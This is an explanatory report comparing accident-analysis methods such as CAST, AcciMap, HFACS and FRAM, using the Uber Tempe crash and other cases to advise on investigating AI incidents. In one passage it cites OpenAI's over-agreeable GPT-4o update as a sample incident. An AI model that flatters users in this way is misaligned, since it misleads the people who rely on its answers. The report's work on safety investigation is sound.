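Stanton studied the Tempe crash to help the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, choose a method for investigating road crashes. Britain had national bodies to investigate air, sea and rail accidents but none for road crashes, which killed about 1,700 people a year. The government had given the foundation £480,000 to trial new approaches to investigating them.

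He applied eight methods to the crash. Besides the four discussed here, they included fault trees and EAST, a network method he had helped create. The NTSB had published only a short preliminary report, so Stanton also used press coverage. He and two other human-factors experts, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, then rated the methods. The table gives their ratings for four of the methods. The counts in its first two rows come from Stanton's academic paper on the same study.

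| | AcciMap | CAST | HFACS | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System levels covered, out of 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Tenets of accident causation met, out of 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Ease of use | High | Low | High | Low |
| Time to apply | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Reliance on subject experts | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Training needed | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Built-in categories | No | Yes | Yes | No |
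| Evidence of reliability | Medium | "N/A" | Medium | "N/A" |

The tenets are Rasmussen's principles of how accidents happen. For example, several people contribute, communication between levels is poor, and performance drifts from safe to unsafe under pressures such as cost. AcciMap met all of them except the one about drift. CAST was the only other method to cover every level from equipment to government policy, but the experts rated it hard to use, slow and heavily dependent on specialists.

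Stanton recommended using AcciMap with an Actor Map, which charts everyone who could have influenced the accident. He also wanted the foundation to develop standard categories and training materials, and to run a pilot study before investigators used the method routinely.

### What the methods found at Tempe

The Actor Map showed 19 actors, and the AcciMap had 39 decisions, actions and events across eight levels, including two that Stanton added for national committees and international bodies. At the top, the AcciMap included the lack of technical standards and the race to release the first fully driverless car. Near the bottom, it included the location of a homeless shelter, which made the brick path a natural place for Elaine Herzberg to cross.

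This breadth led to 21 recommendations, including new standards for road tests, fencing along the central reservation, and a rule that drivers put their phones in the glovebox. Stanton also recommended having two people in each car, which Uber later decided to do.

Seven of the 13 functions in the FRAM analysis did not work as safe operation required. Three were Herzberg's (reading the sign, finding a safe place to cross and checking for traffic), two were the software's (classifying the obstacle and warning the driver), and two were the driver's (watching the road and controlling the car). The 13 functions did not include supervising test drivers or approving tests on public roads, so the analysis could not lead to a recommendation about either.

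Stanton's analysis also made little use of FRAM's main idea, because Stanton marked which functions went wrong that night but did not describe how they usually varied. A fuller analysis might have examined the driver's glances at the road on her earlier laps of the route, and how often the software changed an object's label on a normal evening, but those records were not public at the time.

With HFACS, Stanton recorded 12 failings: three unsafe acts, six preconditions, two failures of supervision and one organisational failure. The analysis did not extend above the level of Uber. One supervision failure was that Uber had not identified drivers' risky behaviour when it planned the tests. HFACS has a category for supervision, which prompts the analyst to look for such failings.

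Stanton's CAST analysis used a control structure running from international bodies down to the road. Volvo had let Uber switch off the car's emergency braking, governments had no rules for assessing the risks of the tests, and Uber's training did not stop drivers using their phones. Stanton also listed the police's failure to arrest Herzberg for being under the influence of drugs. Stanton concluded that there were failures at every level, "to do mainly with control rather than feedback".

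### How well the results stand up

The final investigation contradicts that conclusion about feedback. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight of its test drivers among the contributing factors, along with inadequate risk assessment and a lack of measures against drivers' complacency. Managers rarely checked the video of their drivers, so in CAST terms they were controllers who seldom looked at their feedback.

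Stanton could not have known all this in 2019. But he could have asked what feedback Uber's managers received, even if the answer was "not established". In his EAST analysis of the same preliminary facts, he noted that the car did not monitor the driver's alertness, which is another missing source of feedback. The AcciMap, which he preferred, has no box for supervising drivers.

The CAST was also incomplete. Stanton describes the method as having two outputs, a control structure and a more detailed analysis of key people in it, but he gives only the control structure for Tempe. The analysis would have covered what those people knew and why their decisions seemed reasonable to them, so his study is better evidence about drawing a CAST diagram than about carrying out a whole CAST.

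The preliminary facts limited the other analyses too. Stanton attributed the lack of emergency braking to Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's system. He did not mention the one-second delay in Uber's own software, which the NTSB documented later. None of his 21 recommendations concerns that delay or the way the software discarded an object's past movement. He warned that the details might change, but thought this was unlikely to affect the comparison of methods. He was probably right about how easy the methods are to use. But nobody can tell from preliminary facts which method would have made the best use of the car's detailed records, and an AI investigation may depend on that kind of evidence.

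The ratings are expert judgement. Stanton, Salmon and Walker often write together, and the study doesn't measure how far they agreed. Stanton's own method, EAST, didn't come first, which counts in their favour. The "N/A" entries for reliability stand for "not applicable", but reliability matters for any method. They probably mean that there was little or no evidence of reliability, which the academic paper says was true of most of the methods.

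The choice of criteria also favoured AcciMap. The seven tenets come from Rasmussen, who invented AcciMap, and Stanton acknowledges that its high score is therefore no surprise. The criteria did not include whether a method explains why people acted as they did, which is the main purpose of CAST and, by Stanton's own account, AcciMap's weakness. AcciMap was still a sensible recommendation for a national programme whose staff have to learn a method quickly and compare many crashes, but an AI company investigating one serious incident has different needs.

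### Comparisons on other accidents

In February 2007, an express train derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England because the bars holding a set of points together had failed. One passenger died. Five days earlier, a track manager had forgotten to inspect the points, and nobody at a review meeting the next day noticed the omission.

*Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) uses this derailment to compare CAST, AcciMap and a model that Australian transport investigators developed from Reason's Swiss Cheese Model. CAST took about twice as long as either of the others. It also spread its findings over several documents, which would make them harder to explain to people outside the field than the single chart each of the other two produced.

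But neither chart showed how missing or poor feedback had affected managers' decisions. CAST requires analysts to record this for each part of the system. The Tempe AcciMap also left this out.

AcciMap users can fill the gap by adding an Actor Map and an InfoFlowMap, which shows how the decision-makers communicated. Underwood and Waterson estimated that using AcciMap with both additions would take about as long as using CAST. AcciMap is therefore faster partly because it leaves out work that an investigator may need to do anyway.

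Underwood did the CAST analysis, Waterson did the AcciMap, and each checked the other's results. Both analyses relied on the official report, which had no information about national government for the AcciMap. It also had too little history to complete the CAST step that examines how a system's controls changed over time. That step should give CAST an advantage in finding gradual drift, but only if investigators have collected the history.

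Underwood and Waterson thought the Australian model suited working investigators, who have to finish quickly, while CAST might suit researchers better and AcciMap could serve both. They did not name an overall winner, so Stanton's academic paper overstates the study's support for AcciMap by including it among those that found AcciMap superior.

Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP by using each to analyse the drowning of six students and their teacher on a guided walk in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge. They found significant differences between the results and recommended AcciMap with categories designed for each field. A different analyst applied each method, so some of the differences may have come from the analysts. Salmon was also one of the three experts who later rated the methods for Stanton, so the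 two recommendations are not fully independent.

Researchers have made similar comparisons in defence and on the railways. Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, used AcciMap, HFACS, STAMP and EAST to examine the shooting down of Black Hawk helicopters by friendly forces. *Through a different lens* (2012) applied AcciMap, STAMP and Cognitive Work Analysis to a level crossing crash at Kerang, Australia, where a lorry hit a train and killed eleven passengers. Both add to the evidence that analysts can use these methods in very different settings. But each covers a single accident, like the other comparisons, so they can't show that one method is generally better.

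Work on automated driving has given FRAM a more suitable test. In the doctoral thesis *The Contribution of Automated Driving to Road Traffic Safety*, Grabbe (2024) used FRAM to compare how people and automated systems overtake. The thesis examines how drivers avoid accidents as well as how accidents develop, so it makes fuller use of normal variation than Stanton's analysis did. Grabbe considers FRAM essential for judging the safety of automated driving, but calls the work a small-scale foundation and leaves large-scale use in industry to future research. Hollnagel, who invented FRAM, was one of the thesis examiners.

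### Matching the method to the question

CAST is probably the best choice for one serious incident when the analyst can interview the people involved. For OpenAI's over-agreeable GPT-4o update, for example, an AcciMap could show the missing sycophancy test and the testers' doubts. With CAST, the analyst would also have to establish why the people who approved the release set those doubts aside. The answer would show whether OpenAI needed another test, a different approval rule, or both.

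Without interviews or internal records, much of a CAST would be guesswork. An analyst who has only press reports and a company statement could draw an AcciMap faster than a CAST, and it would have fewer obvious gaps. An AcciMap would also suit a public inquiry that needs a one-page explanation of a case involving many organisations, such as Robodebt. Stanton adds that CAST assumes a hierarchy, which organisations don't always follow. In an AcciMap, arrows can run between any two boxes, so an analyst could show how one company's agents affected another company without first deciding which of the two was in control.

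*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, by Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, found no meaningful overall difference in how consistently individual analysts used the two methods, so consistency is little reason to prefer either.

HFACS has fixed categories, which help when coding many incidents, but they were written to describe failures by people. Stanton's analysis of the Tempe crash classed both the software's mislabelling of Herzberg and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking as "technological environment". The first was an error by a learned controller and the second was a choice by engineers, so they need different remedies. Across a hundred AI incidents, that category would probably include many unrelated faults.

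A team coding AI incidents should therefore add categories before it starts, such as a wrong training target, a condition that nobody tested, or access rights that were too broad. Two people should code the same sample to see whether they use the categories consistently. These codes would complement Walsh and Schulker's list of losses and hazards, which records what harm occurred rather than what contributed to it. The team could also use AcciMap with a standard list of factors for each level. Researchers have made such a list for road freight crashes, and Stanton suggests adapting it for cars.

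Whichever categories the team uses, it can count only what investigators wrote down. Stanton notes that data on road crashes mostly concern driving, equipment and surroundings, and say much less about companies and governments. Reports of AI incidents could easily have the same bias, and if few of them mention managers, managers will seem to have contributed to few incidents.

FRAM is worth trying when everyone seems to have been working more or less as usual. An investigator at the clinic in the earlier example would watch how doctors check drafts on quiet and busy days, including days when nothing goes wrong, and might recommend sending complicated cases to a second reader or leaving more time between appointments. FRAM is less suitable for explaining why a regulator permitted the software, because it doesn't normally extend to government and regulators.

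Analysts can also combine methods. They could start with an Actor Map, because it takes little training and helps them avoid leaving people out. In the hospital risk-score case, it might have prompted Walsh and Schulker to include the software supplier and the insurers. Analysts could then use CAST on the few controllers who could have prevented the loss, and FRAM on any part of the daily work that the interviews didn't explain. They could use an AcciMap to present the findings to people who won't read the full analysis.

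Using several methods on the same evidence doesn't make that evidence more reliable. Stanton's eight analyses all started from the same incomplete account of the braking, so their agreement did not independently confirm it. An analyst with a few days to spare would often learn more by obtaining the software's logs or interviewing a supervisor than by applying another method.

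## How far analysts agree, what an analysis costs and who uses CAST for AI

Two analysts can use the same method on the same accident and still disagree about its causes. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four studies of the Sewol disaster of April 2014, in which more than 300 passengers died on a South Korean ferry. Two of the studies used AcciMap and two used STAMP. The two STAMP studies shared 65 per cent of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap studies shared 38 per cent.

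Each figure comes from a single pair of studies, so other analysts might have reversed the order. The overlap between AcciMap and STAMP was as low as 8 per cent. Filho and colleagues treat that figure as a measure of validity, but it can't show whether either method was right. Differences in wording may explain part of the low overlap, since AcciMap users list decisions and events while STAMP users describe failures of control.

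### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

Hulme and colleagues ran a more controlled test in Australia in 2020. Thirty people, most of them working in safety or human factors, learned CAST, AcciMap and a newer method called AcciNet. They spent an hour applying each method to Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. The researchers compared each person's two attempts, and also compared the second attempts of ten experienced participants with one another.

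The participants did only part of a CAST. They received a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 contributory factors. Their job was to assign each factor to a link and then classify it as a type of control or feedback failure. Hulme and colleagues scored agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

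When the score compares analyst A with analyst B, H is the number of answers both gave, FA the number only A gave, M the number only B gave, and CR the number of available answers that neither gave. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship between their answers.

Suppose two analysts assign the 17 factors and agree on nine of them. H is then 9, and FA and M are 8 each. There are 17 × 14 = 238 possible assignments, which leaves 213 that neither analyst chose:

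MCC = (9 × 213 − 8 × 8) / (17 × 221) = 0.49

That matches the median score for CAST between different analysts, although the real score also covered the classification task. The researchers counted 0.8 as a strong correlation.

| | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts (median) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST. This is a reason, though not a strong one, to prefer CAST in an organisation where several people analyse incidents separately. AcciMap users had to draw the relationships between 37 factors, which leaves more room for disagreement than sorting 17 factors. Hulme and colleagues also suggest that the ready-made control structure may explain the higher agreement with CAST.

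In a real investigation, analysts have to draw that structure and find the factors themselves. Hulme and colleagues expect agreement would have been lower if participants had done this. More training might raise agreement, since only two of the 30 participants rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high beforehand. The study did not test teams, though many organisations would have a team carry out a CAST.

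Analysts can also agree and be wrong. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' results with an expert analysis and found that none of the three methods gave satisfactory results. The expert analysis could itself be wrong, so a participant who differed from it may sometimes have been right. STPA also showed weak to moderate reliability and validity in a similar test. It did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme), where it came closest of four methods to a benchmark. But a different analyst used each method, so STPA's result may reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

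### Which disagreements matter

Some differences between diagrams are harmless. Ruben Barroso, a reliability engineer at Google, has published two versions of a CAST analysis of an error in Google Maps. Google had imported a US Census dataset, and the word "(balance)" began to appear after the names of cities such as Indianapolis. The first version, *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2025), shows controllers called "Program Management" and "Evaluation". The version from a year later shows a dataset import team and a group of geospatial specialists instead.

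The explanation barely changed. In both versions, the people responsible for the import policy were importing city data from the census for the first time, and they expected it to be as uniform across states as earlier datasets. A reader of either version could recommend reviewing the policy whenever a new kind of data arrives.

Disagreement about what happened is more serious. Google's original review of the incident listed a quick rollback of the data among the things that went well. In the CAST analysis, Barroso found that engineers had delayed the fix because they thought a rollback might take a long time and other staff would make quick manual corrections. These then conflicted with the rollback. A manager who read only the original review would have had less reason to change how engineers decide on a rollback.

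Leaving out a controller can matter even more, because it then receives no recommendations. Hulme and colleagues describe a healthcare study in which three teams used AcciMap to analyse the same incident. The teams agreed more about the physical events than about the organisations, and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. If CAST users show the same pattern, they will agree least about managers and regulators, where CAST is supposed to add most.

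Researchers have tested analysts' recommendations less than their diagrams. Filho and colleagues found that the STAMP studies of the Sewol produced a wider range of recommendations at different levels of the system, while the AcciMap studies concentrated on the system as a whole. Hulme and colleagues did not ask their participants for recommendations. So there is little evidence on whether two CAST teams would give an AI company the same recommendations, which is probably what the company most wants to know.

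A defender of CAST can reply that its purpose is learning, and that an accident has more than one lesson. If one team finds a missing test and another finds a rushed approval, the company can fix both. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested the validity of a different method, Net-HARMS, and gives this argument some support. Individuals did poorly against an expert analysis, but their results became significantly more valid when the researchers pooled them.

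Hulme and colleagues warn that pooling unreliable analyses also collects more false findings. A false finding can lead a company to add an unnecessary approval step, which takes staff away from a useful one. Companies can reduce the problem by having two analysts work separately, then compare their results and look for evidence wherever they differ.

The appeal to learning is much weaker when an analysis affects someone's liberty or a company's licence. Kee, Jun and colleagues report in *A Systemic Analysis of South Korea Sewol Ferry Accident* that by October 2014 the authorities had brought criminal charges against 399 people over the disaster and imprisoned 154 of them. A defendant's fate should not depend on which analyst the court appointed. Similarly, if a regulator suspended a driverless taxi permit because of one CAST analysis, the company could commission another with a different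 emphasis. The regulator could defend its decision more easily if it relied on facts that anyone can check, such as the car's logs and the date a manager learned of a fault. It could still use the CAST analysis to decide which facts to look for.

### Hours, interviews and training

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much time or money a full CAST analysis of an AI incident takes. It would take longer than the one-hour sessions in Australia, because the researchers had already drawn the control structure and found the factors before those sessions. Underwood and Waterson, and separately Stanton, found CAST slower than AcciMap, but neither comparison includes an estimate that an AI company could use for its budget.

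Google gives a more useful, though vague, figure for STPA. In an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, its engineers say STPA takes "engineer-weeks of work per analysis", which they call relatively little for hundreds of scenarios. A CAST analysis covers one event, so it needs fewer scenarios, but the analyst must also reconstruct what people knew at the time.

Interviews can therefore take up much of the budget. The hospital blood-test analysis involved ten controllers and 22 interviews. If each interview took four hours, including preparation and notes, the total would be 88 hours, or more than two working weeks for one person. Adding a supplier or a regulator to the control structure means more interviews, and an outside organisation may take months to agree to them.

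The number of boxes in a control structure depends partly on skill. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, says a typical control structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes, but one with four showed that a controller lacked the feedback it needed to make decisions. Google's instructors found that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to choose the right level of detail. Each of the seven people in the first workshop also brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. A CAST team needs knowledge of both the method and the system, which one person seldom has.

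Google began STPA training in 2021 with a class of 40. Engineers found examples such as the crash of the Mars Polar Lander interesting but irrelevant to their software, so Holthaus and colleagues built new lessons around Google's own outages. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google's next attempt uses short recordings with homework, so that engineers analyse a real system as they learn. Google is also adapting STPA to be more practical for commercial software, according to its *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

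This experience is all with STPA, but CAST analysts have to draw the same kind of diagram. If an AI company sent a few engineers on a course and then relied on them to run a CAST after its next incident, the results would probably be disappointing. It would do better to have them first work through an old incident with an experienced analyst.

### Google's use of CAST, and the missing AI cases

Barroso said in March 2026 that Google had applied CAST to major incidents for three years. Google says more cautiously on its website that it "is exploring" STAMP and uses CAST to improve its reviews of past incidents. Both statements could be true if some Google engineers use CAST regularly and most do not.

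The misnamed cities incident shows what Google thinks it gains from CAST. The original review found two root causes. The evaluation tool could not detect wrong city names, and staff had no set method for choosing which states to check. Only six of the 50 states contained misnamed cities, so a random check of four states would have had a 59 per cent chance of missing all six, and a check of ten would still have had a 24 per cent chance.

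The review led to sensible repairs, including an automatic check for unusual characters and a rule to look at prominent cities. These would catch another "(balance)" but might miss a different kind of local error. In the CAST analysis, Barroso asked why the import team had thought its policy was good enough. Earlier datasets had been uniform, so staff could judge the rest by checking a few states. The amount of data had also grown, while evaluation, tools and incident response had become less adequate for it.

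Barroso concludes that CAST produced far better lessons and recommendations than root cause analysis. He may be right, but he is an advocate of CAST, was judging his own work and had the original review to build on. In a fairer test, two similar teams would get the same records and the same number of days, and engineers would rate their recommendations without knowing which method each team had used.

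The fault was in imported data and the checks on it, not in a learned controller. Neither Google nor any other AI developer appears to have reported using CAST on a failure of one of its AI models. According to Dobbe, public bodies have made no more progress than the developers.

### Why organisations settle for one cause

Investigators often stop at an event because it is familiar, explains the incident simply, or suggests something they can fix. Barroso adds that they may stop because the explanation is politically acceptable or because they don't know how to look beyond a person's action. In the Maps case, they could have stopped at the specialists' failure to check the right states.

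Customers can add to this pressure. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a software engineer's blog post, reproduces a disguised letter from a supplier whose system had stopped responding. The support staff blamed a setting that was incompatible with another, promised to block the combination, and guaranteed the problem would not recur. They did not ask why an engineer could change such settings without anyone testing them together. The post's author, who does not claim to be a CAST expert, thinks customers usually want an apology and managers dislike paying for an analysis that uncovers problems they can't fix.

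The author recommends analysing fewer incidents more thoroughly. An AI company could do the same by reserving CAST for serious losses and unexplained near misses. It could give the customer a short account of the immediate fault straight away and say that the full analysis will take longer.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. A good CAST analysis describes what managers knew and why they approved a release, which is information an opposing lawyer would want. Companies also have trade secrets to protect in their training methods and safeguards. They could publish the control structure and recommendations and withhold the interview notes, but outsiders could not then check whether the explanations were true.

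Fast releases reduce the value of some findings. If an analysis takes six weeks and the developer replaces the model after four, a recommendation about that model's training may arrive too late. Recommendations about who can delay a release, or what happens when a tester is uneasy, will still apply to the next model. When time is short, it makes sense to restore a safe version first and then focus the CAST analysis on the approval process.

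### When a finished analysis passes for safety

A completed report can reassure managers who have changed very little. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns against carrying out risk-management tasks as an end in themselves, and describes some audits and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". It also says that the developers of the hospital risk score were explicitly concerned about bias, but they still chose a target that hid it. A record of their concern might have reassured a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

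Leveson gives an older example, the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod near Kandahar. The accident report concluded that those responsible for safety assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than looking for unsafe features in its design. Leveson argues that this is typical when engineers analyse a finished design, because a serious problem would then be very expensive to fix.

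CAST is less exposed to this pressure, since an accident has already shown that something was wrong. But analysts start from one loss, so a company that carried out every recommendation from a CAST on a car crash could still have a dangerous car. It would also need an STPA or something similar.

A safeguard can also exist without working. In 2021, an automatic program at Google received wrong figures and calculated that an important internal service needed far less computing capacity than it was using. Google had foreseen that such a program might make mistakes, so the system delayed each reduction for several weeks to give someone time to object. But the system notified no one of the pending reduction. It took effect, and a significant outage followed.

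Someone reviewing the design beforehand could have counted the delay as a safety measure. It would have been more useful to schedule a harmless but wrong reduction and see whether anybody stopped it. Companies can test the recommendations from a CAST analysis in the same way, for example by sending a fake severe alert to the staff responsible for pausing an AI agent.

### Language models as assistants

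Much of the work in a CAST analysis consists of reading records and sorting what they contain, so a language model could help. Fowler, Oliveira and Cardoso Júnior (2025), in *Air Accident Analysis with AI*, tried ChatGPT 3.5 on British Airways flight 5390, which lost a cockpit windscreen in 1990 after a maintenance worker fitted it with the wrong bolts. They gave the model nine prompts based on the steps in Leveson's CAST handbook and checked its answers against the official report.

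The researchers accepted one of the model's nine answers unchanged and added to seven others. The control structure needed the most help. At first, the model included only maintenance technicians and their procedures. When asked for a wider view, it added the airline's quality control and the aviation authority but left out air traffic control. On the third attempt, it included air traffic control but placed it under the crew's command. According to the paper's table of prompts, the researchers supplied the whole final diagram, but the main text describes their intervention as partial. The model also gave a part number that did not match the one in the official report.

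The researchers accepted one answer unchanged, a list of 13 safety constraints, but it is weaker than their verdict suggests. It included "Periodic refresher training" and "Design with safety redundancies", which are remedies. A constraint would state a condition that the aircraft must meet, such as the windscreen staying in place at the highest cabin pressure. An analyst who starts with remedies chooses a fix before finding out why the existing controls failed.

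ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and current models would probably avoid most of these mistakes. The choice of accident is a larger problem. Its official report had been public for decades, so the test could not separate skill at CAST from knowledge of the published findings. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that the causes were already clear and that the model did not have to infer anything still under investigation. A better test would give the same records of an unpublished incident to a model and to several experienced teams, and count what each missed or invented.

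Until someone runs such a test, models are most safely used for tasks where a person can quickly check the result. A model could build a timeline in which every entry links to a log or a message, or find sentences in a draft that use "should have" to blame someone. It could also classify the contributory factors independently, so that the human analyst can examine where the two classifications differ. Hulme and colleagues suggest that models might propose relationships between factors, but note that nobody had yet tested this.

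The riskiest use is asking a model why a manager or engineer made a decision. The model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, and in writing it looks the same as a reason given in an interview. The analyst could have the model suggest several explanations to ask about in interviews, but leave them out of the findings unless a person or other evidence confirms them.

### A checklist for a finished CAST report

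A reader who was not part of the investigation can judge a CAST report by asking these questions:

- Have the analysts defined the loss as harm to someone, and the safety constraint as a condition that would prevent it?
- Which organisations did they leave out of the control structure, and do they give a reason other than lack of access?
- Can you trace each belief they attribute to a person or a model to an interview, a log or an experiment? Have they marked the others "not established"?
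- If a learned controller was involved, did they examine the people who chose its data, training target and release tests?
- Did a second analyst work separately on at least part of the case, and how did the two settle their differences?
- Who paid for the analysis, and could that person or company remove anything from it?
- Does every recommendation have an owner with the money and authority to carry it out?
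- Have the analysts looked for new hazards that their recommendations could create?
- What measurement or drill would show that a repair had failed, and who would see the result?
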